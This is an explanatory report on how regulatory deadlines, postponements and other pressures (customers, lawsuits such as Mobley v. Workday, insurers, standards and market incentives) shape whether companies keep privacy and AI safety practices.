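Websites, like AI products, change often, but researchers can record each change by visiting them. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, websites kept their new privacy notices. By the end of that year, though, they were using about as many outside services, such as advertising and visitor tracking, as before. In California, most sites that posted a required opt-out link left it up through repeated changes in the law, but many didn't update its wording.

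### A deadline that never moved

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. Legislators didn't postpone the deadline, so the GDPR shows how companies prepare when the date is certain.

Most websites left their GDPR privacy policy updates until late. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) followed 6,759 sites drawn from the 500 most popular in each of the 28 EU member states, and used archived copies to look further back. More than 60% of sites made no change to their privacy policies in 2016 or 2017, and half updated them in the last month before the deadline. Another 118 sites changed their policies in the month after the deadline, for the first time since early 2016.

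A late rush to comply therefore doesn't by itself show that companies doubt a law will survive. European employers might have been about as slow to prepare for the AI Act in 2025 even if nobody had been lobbying for a delay.

Privacy policies and cookie notices are easy for visitors and regulators to see. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examined whether sites also changed what they did with data. The researchers visited more than 27,000 sites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and counted the outside companies each site used to sell advertising, host content or measure its audience.

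| Practice | Before the deadline | Just after | Late 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a privacy policy | 79.6% | 84.5% | About 85% |
| Sites with a cookie notice | 46.1% | 62.1% | About 63% |
| Outside services per site | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising services per site | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The first two rows come from Degeling and colleagues and the others from Johnson and colleagues. Policies and notices stayed up, and only ten sites removed their policy between May and October, mostly because of a redesign. The number of outside services fell by about 15% within a week of the deadline and then recovered. Three-quarters of the drop came in the first few days.

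A site can remove an advertising service in an afternoon and restore it just as easily. Companies therefore had little reason to act early, and little stopped them from reversing the change once the deadline passed without penalties. European regulators issued few fines of any kind in 2018. They fined nobody in this industry until December 2020, when the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Advertising services, which regulators criticised most, were still 6% below their old level at the end of 2018. This may be because regulators' attention helps to keep a practice in place, though other differences between the types of service could also explain it.

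The size of the possible penalty may also have mattered. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more services than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, even if little of it comes from Europe.

Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, since the GDPR also influenced how sites outside Europe behaved. Sites' use of outside services had grown by about 6% in the year before the deadline. If that growth had continued, the average site would have used about 15 services by the end of 2018, so the GDPR may have had a small lasting effect even though the average returned to 14.6.

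Automated counts can also miss trackers. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) warns that a program that never clicks "accept" on a cookie notice detects fewer trackers than a real visitor would encounter, so part of the apparent fall after the GDPR comes from the method. Johnson and colleagues checked for this and found no sign that sites with consent tools had started to hide all their services from the program. Undercounting can't easily explain the recovery either, because the spread of cookie notices should have made the later counts too low.

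Degeling and colleagues found no significant change in tracking. They compared January with June, so growth in the spring and a partial recovery after May could have hidden some of the dip. A small minority of companies did change their practices. The study found 146 sites that had stopped using advertising or tracking services, and 37 that waited for a visitor's explicit consent before tracking.

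### California's moving target

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to learn what data a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop the company from selling it. A company that sells data must normally put an opt-out link on its homepage. The link is easy to add, but the required wording has changed more than once.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | The legislature passes the act |
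| September 2018 and October 2019 | The legislature amends it before it applies |
| January 2020 | The act applies, and sites need a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link |
| October 2020 | The state stops accepting the shorter "Do Not Sell My Info" |
| November 2020 | Voters approve a ballot measure that expands the act from 2023 |
| January 2023 | The expanded act applies, and the link must say "Do Not Sell or Share" or use an approved alternative |
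| June 2023 | A court delays enforcement of the new regulations until March 2024 |
| February 2024 | An appeals court reverses the delay |

The ballot measure also created the privacy agency that later wrote California's rules on automated decisions.

In *Setting the Bar Low*, Van Nortwick and Wilson (2022) checked about half a million English-language homepages in the summer of 2020 and again at the end of the year. They estimated that 9,998 of the sites had enough Californian visitors for the act to apply, and only 18% of these had the link. The estimate is rough because it relies on one month of visitor figures from a marketing firm and assumes that California's share of visitors is the same for every site. Some of the sites may not have sold data, but most carried third-party advertising or tracking, which usually involves passing on visitors' data.

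Few companies that posted a link took it down. Between the two checks, about 8% of the sites that had a link (793) removed it, and 2,369 sites added one.

Far fewer companies kept the link up to date. In the summer, 3,806 sites used the shorter wording that the state stopped accepting in October. By the end of the year, 876 of them (23%) had switched. Van Nortwick and Wilson conclude that most companies had probably made their site compliant once and considered the work finished. However, the companies had only a month or two to react, so some of those that hadn't switched may have been slow.

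In a later and longer study, *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) visited 1,016 sites twice a month from January to July 2023, the first seven months of the expanded act. When first checked, 298 sites used the old "Do Not Sell" wording, and 146 of them had changed it by July. About half the companies with the old wording therefore adapted within seven months, before any agency was enforcing the new rules.

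Of the 496 sites that the law probably covered, 70% had a link by the end of July. Fewer than 30% of those without a link stated that they didn't sell personal data. Tran and colleagues chose American companies with at least $25 million in yearly revenue, while Van Nortwick and Wilson chose sites by visitor numbers, so the two studies don't show that compliance rose from 18% to 70% in three years. Tran and colleagues' measurements ended about a month after the court delayed enforcement, too soon to show whether companies slowed down because of the delay.

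The ballot measure also released some companies from the act by raising one of its thresholds from 50,000 Californians a year to 100,000. In Van Nortwick and Wilson's sample, this would cut the number of sites the act covers because of how many Californians visit them from 9,998 to 5,417. A company between the two thresholds that had prepared on time might no longer need its opt-out process.

### Extending the link to other states

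Many companies appeared to offer California's privacy rights to people in other states. Tran and colleagues visited each site from five states, including Illinois, which had no comparable privacy law. Of the 581 sites that showed the link in at least one state, 453 (78%) showed it in all five. Only nine showed it in California alone.

With a single national version, these companies don't have to change the site whenever another state passes or postpones a law. Other companies changed their sites as each state's law took effect. The number of sites showing the link in Colorado rose noticeably as the state's privacy law took effect in July 2023, and 55 sites showed it only in California and Virginia.

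Sites that showed the link didn't always grant the right, though. Walmart's site showed the link to visitors in Illinois, but told those who clicked it and gave Illinois as their home that further requests weren't available in their state. Tran and colleagues didn't test how many other sites did this, so 78% is an upper limit on the share of sites in their sample that extended the right itself to all five states.

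A program that looks for links also misses obstacles that people meet when they make a request, even if the homepage link is perfectly worded. In the first year of enforcement, California's attorney general told companies to stop charging fees for requests to see personal data, demanding notarised proof of identity, and verifying people who only wanted to opt out of the sale of their data, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2021).

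### How a vague standard gave privacy officers more power

Companies don't always do less when the law is uncertain. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, published in 2011 by the law professors Bamberger and Mulligan, was the first study in fifteen years of how American companies manage privacy. The previous one, from 1994, examined seven companies and found that they neglected privacy because the law was ambiguous and enforcement was lax. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. The law was still ambiguous, but these officers were now often part of senior management.

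The officers said that the ambiguity had helped them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair" or "deceptive" business practices, and had begun to apply this power to privacy. What counts as unfair depends partly on what customers expect, which changes with technology. Senior managers couldn't look up the answer in a statute, so they relied on the officers to keep track of regulators, campaigners and other companies. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) reports that the officers spent about half their time on these outside contacts. One officer recalled that management had no clear idea of what it wanted except "a wonderful privacy program".

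This authority affected how companies designed products. The officers placed trained staff in business units to raise privacy problems during design, not only right before launch. They also added privacy to the company's existing audits and risk reviews, which gave them information from across the company and sometimes access to its board. Both practices could continue after a particular law was repealed or replaced.

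Bamberger and Mulligan warn that more detailed rules could weaken these officers, because a company that only has to follow a checklist has less need for a senior expert. Their European interviews partly support this. In Spain, privacy officers concentrated on legal compliance and had little contact with business units. But leading German companies had programmes as strong as the American ones, even though Germany and Spain were implementing the same EU directive. Companies can therefore have powerful privacy officers without an ambiguous law.

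### Why these companies didn't wait

Companies had less reason to wait on privacy than on a postponed AI law, so this case doesn't necessarily contradict the theory that uncertainty makes companies wait. The FTC could already act against a company that got privacy wrong, and there was no date on which the standard would become final. A company facing a postponed AI law isn't yet liable under it and can expect to know more in a year. Hiring an expert is also a flexible response to a moving standard, since the same person can deal with the next version.

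Ambiguity can't explain the change on its own, because American privacy law was also ambiguous in 1994, when companies neglected privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan point to several things that had happened since:

- **Enforcement.** The FTC's cases turned a vague standard into a real risk. The agency also held workshops and investigations at which companies, campaigners and academics worked out what the standard should mean.
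- **Breach-notification laws.** States began to require companies to tell people when their data had leaked. A careless company could now lose money and customers even if no regulator had been watching it. Compared with the FTC's standard, this was a fairly specific duty, so American companies weren't responding to ambiguity alone.
- **The profession.** By 2010 there were about 6,500 privacy professionals, according to the authors' summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (2010). They compared methods across companies, which gave each of them a standard to hold an employer to.

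Press coverage, campaigners and European limits on sending data abroad added to the pressure. All these pressures grew over the same years, and the interviews had no comparison group of companies that escaped them, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The evidence is probably strongest for enforcement, because the 1994 study gave lax enforcement as one reason companies neglected privacy. New York City's hiring law is also weakly enforced, so companies subject to it are in a situation similar to the one in 1994.

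Bamberger and Mulligan also describe how Yahoo changed its response to government demands for data. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who went to prison. After lawsuits and a hostile congressional hearing, Yahoo gave its privacy staff more power and money. Several years later it fought the US National Security Agency in a secret court over demands for customer data. In an interview with the law professor Daniel Solove, Bamberger and Mulligan stressed that the law on the books had not changed between the two cases. But the cases involved different governments and different demands, so the changes to the privacy staff may not have been the only reason Yahoo acted differently.

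### How far the interviews generalise

Bamberger and Mulligan chose their interviewees by reputation, and most worked for large companies with a public image to protect. They say they did not intend the results to apply to companies in general. Other companies may be quite different, since the website studies found that most of the sites California's law probably covered in 2020 lacked even the opt-out link.

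Privacy officers also have an incentive to describe their jobs as influential. Bamberger and Mulligan partly guarded against this by examining organisation charts and internal documents and by talking to managers and engineers at the same companies.

A senior privacy officer with a large budget might still have little effect on products. Waldman (2017), in *Designing Without Privacy*, replied that privacy officers can set policies at the top but can't make privacy part of a company's routine unless the engineers who design the products also make it a priority. In a later article, *Privacy Law's False Promise*, he applied Edelman's idea of symbolic compliance to privacy, arguing that laws that look strong as written can be reduced to paperwork in practice. Waldman's account and the one he was answering may describe different companies, or different levels of the same company.

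The FTC has also become less willing to use its power broadly. AdExchanger reported that the agency's head of consumer protection under Chairman Andrew Ferguson criticised the previous administration for "pretending that Section 5 is a broad delegation of authority". Section 5 prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. If the threat of open-ended enforcement gave American privacy officers their influence, that influence should now decline, unless state laws or customers make up for it.

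### Smaller privacy teams

Recent surveys suggest that privacy teams are losing staff, but they don't show why. ISACA (2026), an association for technology professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals worldwide. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Half the respondents expected their budget to fall over the next 12 months, and 22% expected it to rise.

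| | All respondents | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy budget is too small | 43% | 44% |
| Expect a smaller budget next year | 50% | 54% |
| Too few technical privacy staff | 47% | 51% |
| Too few legal and compliance staff | 37% | 39% |

The drop in the median from eight to five is large enough to suggest that the sample changed. ISACA surveys its own community, and if more people from small companies answered this time, the median would fall even if no company had cut staff. ISACA also sells privacy training and certificates, so it has a commercial interest in reports of a skills shortage. Most of the budget figures are expectations, so some of the cuts may not happen.

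Practices seem to have changed less than staffing. The share of respondents whose organisation always or frequently considered privacy when building new products fell from 62% to 58%. If the staffing figures are right, companies may be doing nearly the same work with fewer people, or doing it less thoroughly. Automation probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because only 13% of respondents used AI for privacy work.

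The decline can't be a response to the EU's plan to amend the GDPR, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, two months after ISACA's fieldwork. Many respondents outside Europe also expected smaller budgets. The European figures imply that their share was about 49%, only five percentage points lower than in Europe, although the GDPR also binds many companies based outside the EU.

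Legislators have not finished work on the GDPR proposal, so European companies face uncertainty similar to that over the high-risk AI rules before July 2026. But the existing GDPR still applies in full. A company that cuts its privacy team in the hope of lighter rules can be fined for violations in the meantime, whereas a company that had delayed its work on the high-risk AI rules had not yet broken any of them.

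## What besides the statute keeps a safety practice in place?

When legislators postpone or repeal an AI law, a company may have other reasons to continue its safety work. Its customers may require the work by contract, people its product has harmed may sue under older laws, and its staff may have made the work routine. These pressures are stronger when a failure costs the company or its customers money than when it mainly hurts someone else, such as a job applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects.

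### Customers and public buyers

A business customer can sign a contract that requires its AI supplier to test a product, keep logs or report faults. The supplier must then do this work until the contract ends, even if the law that prompted the request is repealed. Customer demand also makes safety work more reusable, in the sense used in the earlier worked example, because an assessment can help the supplier win a sale even if no regulator will read it.

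The evidence comes mostly from interviews. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining a model's outputs gained internal support once customers visibly wanted it. In another study, German practitioners named client demands, alongside regulation, as a reason for their formal requirements. The interviews cover what practitioners think persuaded their managers, but they don't show that the work continued after a law changed.

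Many customers don't check their AI suppliers. Only 45% of the American employers in Littler's 2026 survey checked their outside AI vendors. Those that do check will tend to care most about failures that could hurt them, such as a leak of their own data. If a contract only requires the supplier to comply with applicable law, it requires less when the law is weakened. A customer may also be several companies removed from the one that trained the model. Practitioners told researchers that it becomes less clear who is responsible along such supply chains, and that they can see little of the decisions made further up.

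Governments are large customers, and they can set conditions on what they buy without passing an AI law. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it. A supplier that wants federal work has a reason to keep good records of its tests. But the memo replaced a Biden administration memo from about a year earlier, and it dropped the instruction to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Procurement rules can change faster than statutes because no legislature has to vote on them.

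### Lawsuits under older law

Discrimination law applied to hiring long before there were AI acts. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes one group without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. The most closely watched test of this doctrine for AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

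Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found no support for treating Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The ruling puts legal pressure on the company best placed to test the software, whereas New York City's audit law binds only employers and employment agencies.

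Workday's potential liability is large. According to Byte Back, Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could cover Workday's screening of people outside the state, because the company allegedly acted from its Californian headquarters. She also let the applicants pursue a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as stand-ins for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). With that many applications at stake, even a small chance of losing could justify a lot of testing. Workday says it tests its products rigorously, but as the defendant it has an interest in saying so.

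Such lawsuits are slow, and applicants struggle to prove what the software did. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In November 2026 the company asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, since most employers reject or ignore most applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Lin breaks up the group, few applicants are likely to sue alone, and vendors will face less pressure.

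Lawsuits can also discourage vendors from testing for bias, though they ought to encourage it. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data exchanged before trial contains no ages. If a vendor doesn't record age, it can't easily test for age bias, and applicants can't easily prove it. A vendor that does test may have to give unfavourable results to the plaintiffs, so a cautious lawyer might advise testing less or keeping the results under legal privilege.

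Older law can change too. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, to stop using disparate impact. The EEOC had earlier backed Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips expects state agencies and private plaintiffs to bring more disparate-impact cases instead, but their rights will vary by location. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to HR Dive. One court covers Illinois and the other Florida, so the same software may carry less legal risk in those states than in California.

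### Insurers are mostly stepping back

An insurer that pays for a client's accidents has a reason to insist on precautions. After heavy losses from ransomware, many cyber insurers began to demand basic controls such as two-factor authentication. If insurers treated AI the same way, a company that stopped testing could lose its coverage even if the statute did not require testing.

So far insurers have more often excluded AI than set conditions for covering it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an optional clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The clause applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury, according to the law firm Fenwick. Jones Day (2026) expects wide adoption and notes that the insurer Berkley has written its own "absolute" AI exclusion.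 By July more insurers were filing such exclusions with regulators, but Insurance Journal (2026) reported that nobody would know how widely insurers used them until clients renewed their policies.

In principle, an insurance exclusion for AI could make a company more careful, because it would have to pay for accidents itself, but only if its managers know about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally argues in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that many companies have lost cover without noticing. Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a product to sell, but others describe similar confusion. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming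 AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a think tank found the market split, with no clear standard and much wording that doesn't mention AI.

The standard exclusion probably matters less for hiring software than for chatbots. It defines generative AI as a trained system able to "create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A job applicant's score may not count as a response. Employers also usually insure against discrimination claims under a separate kind of policy. There appears to be no study of whether any insurer's conditions have changed how a company tests its AI.

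### Regulators of banks and medical devices

Some companies have to do much of this work because of their industry. In 2011 American bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people who didn't build a model check it, and monitor it in use. Bank examiners visit regularly and can ask for the results. Many AI medical devices need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before they can be sold. Banks and the makers of these devices can't drop their testing just because the EU has changed a deadline or Colorado has repealed an act.

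Research on what happens inside such companies is less encouraging. Deng and colleagues found a few studies of finance, healthcare and personnel departments, all areas with existing privacy and discrimination laws. Companies in these studies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely supported it systematically or assigned staff with the right expertise. This looks like symbolic compliance under laws that had been stable for years, so stability alone doesn't produce thorough work. More recent studies in health and finance are more positive, with companies more often assigning people to make models explainable.

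Sector rules can also hinder safety practices. Lenders face limits on collecting the demographic data they would need to test for bias. Privacy rules make it hard for developers of medical AI to share data with the clinicians who could spot the AI's mistakes.

### Standards and the rewards for following them

A company can also organise its safety work around a published standard. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is free and voluntary, and nobody certifies that a company follows it. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. To earn the certificate, a company has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and satisfy an outside certifier, who returns every year. A company that has advertised its certificate to customers would be embarrassed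 to lose it, so it has a reason to keep paying for certification after a repeal.

Deng and colleagues cite two recent studies in which practitioners were adapting frameworks such as NIST's to their own organisations, partly to prepare for emerging regulation. If regulation was their main motive, a delay in the law could weaken it. An ISO certificate concerns how a company manages AI, and doesn't establish that any particular product is safe or fair. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers.

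Legislators can reward the use of a standard with a safe harbour. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing. Discovering the violation through an internal review also gives it a defence, but only if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI guidance or a similar recognised framework. These defences reward companies for looking for problems and make general risk-management work more valuable than preparing for one state's forms.

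The reward from Texas's safe harbour is probably small because it removes little liability. The Texas act bans only intentional discrimination, and a disparate impact isn't enough to prove intent under the act, so most companies had little to fear from the ban anyway. The defence also doesn't protect companies from a federal lawsuit like Mobley's. A safe harbour can also be repealed along with the rest of its statute. Colorado's 2024 act offered a defence to companies that followed NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but the state has since repealed the act.

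### Winning the argument inside the company

Safety work also depends on employees who can persuade managers to fund it. Deng and colleagues identify four arguments that practitioners use or recommend: the work can take little effort, it protects long-term profit and reputation, customers want it, and the law requires it or soon will. They describe the legal argument as a powerful way to secure investment. It makes safety work a condition for selling in a regulated market rather than one team's ethical preference. Practitioners used both existing rules, such as the GDPR, and expected ones, such as the EU AI Act, to make this argument. It worked best in companies with established legal and compliance departments, where managers already took legal risk seriously.

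If practitioners get safety budgets because their companies expect regulation, repeated changes to the law could lose them those budgets before any legal duty changes. For example, a manager might have asked for two testers in December 2025 because the EU's high-risk rules would apply the following August. The finance director could have replied that the European Commission had just proposed a delay, even though the August date was still the law. The manager might then get the testers a year later, or never ask again. Outsiders wouldn't see the effect, because no project would have been cancelled.

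This is an inference, and no study appears to have tested it. The review, whose search ended in August 2025, reports no research on what happens to internal budgets after a delay or repeal. MLex reported in January 2026 that the EU proposal had unsettled AI governance professionals, which is consistent with the inference but doesn't test it. A researcher could test it by comparing how requests for safety staff changed after November 2025 for products the postponed rules cover and for similar products they don't.

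Practitioners who can no longer cite the law to justify safety work can appeal to profit and reputation instead, but this may change the work their companies do. In several studies, practitioners said that profit-based arguments tended to produce superficial compliance. Companies sometimes adopted fairness tools for public relations, or did only the ethical work that also suited the business. Changes to the law could therefore make safety work shallower even where companies keep funding it.

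Once the staff are in place, their habits give safety practices some protection. Some developers now test for fairness habitually, especially where their company supports it. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets, so people keep writing it even when no one mentions a statute. Privacy officers likewise added their checks to reviews the company already ran. But responsible-AI teams are often severely understaffed, and their designers and policy specialists have little job security. When the people who run a routine leave, it is unlikely to last long.

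### How much safety would the market provide?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the incentives to prevent ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. In this model, one provider sells a language model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Each firm can add its own safety training before competing for consumers. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or fines, while the provider pays nothing directly. But the provider can charge more for a safer language model because it is worth more to the firms.

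In the model, a firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / N^β

Here N is the amount of effective safety training data, b is the cost of the accidents that more data could reduce, and β measures how quickly data reduces them. A firm keeps adding data until the next batch costs more than it saves. If the provider hasn't already gone further, this happens at

N = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of data and A measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs.

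Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm that becomes safer and cheaper takes sales from its rivals, and the industry gains nothing from that shift in sales. With five firms, β = 1 and moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each firm's safety level is about 53% above the level that would maximise total profit.

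The provider may invest too little in safety training because it pays the whole cost before bargaining with the firms, and then has to share the benefit with them. If a subscription contract gives each side half the benefit, the provider's data transfers imperfectly to the firms' tasks (ρ = 0.5 in the model), and the firms also add their own data, the provider supplies only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. The shortfall makes safety more expensive but does not reduce it as long as the firms fill the gap themselves. If they rely entirely on the provider, the shortfall can also reduce safety.

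A legal minimum matters in this model only if it is higher than the safety level the market already produces. If the market produces a level of 100, a legal minimum of 80 changes nothing, and neither does repealing it. Repealing a minimum of 120 would let the level fall back to 100. A very strict minimum can also lead firms to stop using the AI model, or lead its provider to leave the market.

However, the market level still depends on the law, because b includes fines. If weaker enforcement halved b and β were 1, firms that do their own safety training would cut the total level by about 29%. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, that all firms have the same costs, and that AI doesn't drive any of them out of business. A rule in the model is either in force or absent, so the model can't represent a company waiting to see whether a law survives. It also leaves out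 catastrophic risks, and the frontier developers' retreat from their costliest voluntary promises is a reason not to rely on competition to limit those.

### People who are not customers

The claim that markets provide enough safety is most convincing when the person harmed is also the person paying. A travel agency whose chatbot misleads customers hears from them and loses their business. An employer with 300 applicants for one job loses little when software wrongly rejects one of them, and may never find out. This harm barely enters b in the model, so neither the employer nor its supplier has much reason to reduce it.

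Tsoy's main measure of welfare doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers. When an appendix adds this harm, the best level of safety investment can rise or fall, because safer AI is cheaper to use, and companies that use more of it may have more accidents in total. The model leaves out people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Counting their losses would change what is best for society but not what is profitable for a company.

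Lawsuits are the main way for such people to make the company bear their losses. The appendix suggests that safety stays the same if a court merely moves existing liability from firms to their provider, because the provider passes it on through higher fees. It suggests that safety rises if the court adds new liability and the accidents are mostly preventable. A ruling against Workday could add liability if employers remained liable as well. But Claims Journal reports little litigation over hiring software, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing that an employer used it. A duty to notify applicants would help, and notice is one of the things a company has least commercial reason to provide.

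### The best and worst protected practices

The list below ranks practices from most to least protected. The ranking is a judgement based on the mechanisms above, because nobody has measured how long each practice lasts without a statute.

| Practice | Main support without an AI statute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for accuracy and security | Customers notice failures | Customers may not test the product themselves |
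| System inventory and technical documentation | Contracts, standards, bank examiners | Records go out of date when staff leave |
| Monitoring and internal incident records | Customers, sector regulators | Costs money every year |
| Impact assessment | Public buyers, ISO/IEC 42001 | Easily becomes paperwork |
| Testing for discrimination | Lawsuits | Bad results can help the other side in court |
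| Human review of decisions | Some sector rules | The people who benefit aren't customers |
| Published audits and reports to authorities | Very little | A customer can ask for results privately |

Testing for discrimination is the hardest practice to rank. A large vendor facing a case like Mobley's has a strong reason to do it, while a small vendor in a state where plaintiffs have weaker claims may have almost none. Published audits rank last because customers, insurers and certifiers can get the information they want privately, and plaintiffs can demand it only after suing.

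Large companies also benefit more from these supports. According to Deng and colleagues, start-ups find it harder to secure time and money for responsible-AI work because they are trying to survive and have no dedicated team. Start-ups are also less likely to have a compliance department that responds to legal risk, and they are less attractive targets for class actions. A start-up that sells to banks or hospitals may face demanding customers, but one that sells cheap screening software to small employers could lose its only strong reason for safety work when a statute is repealed or struck down.
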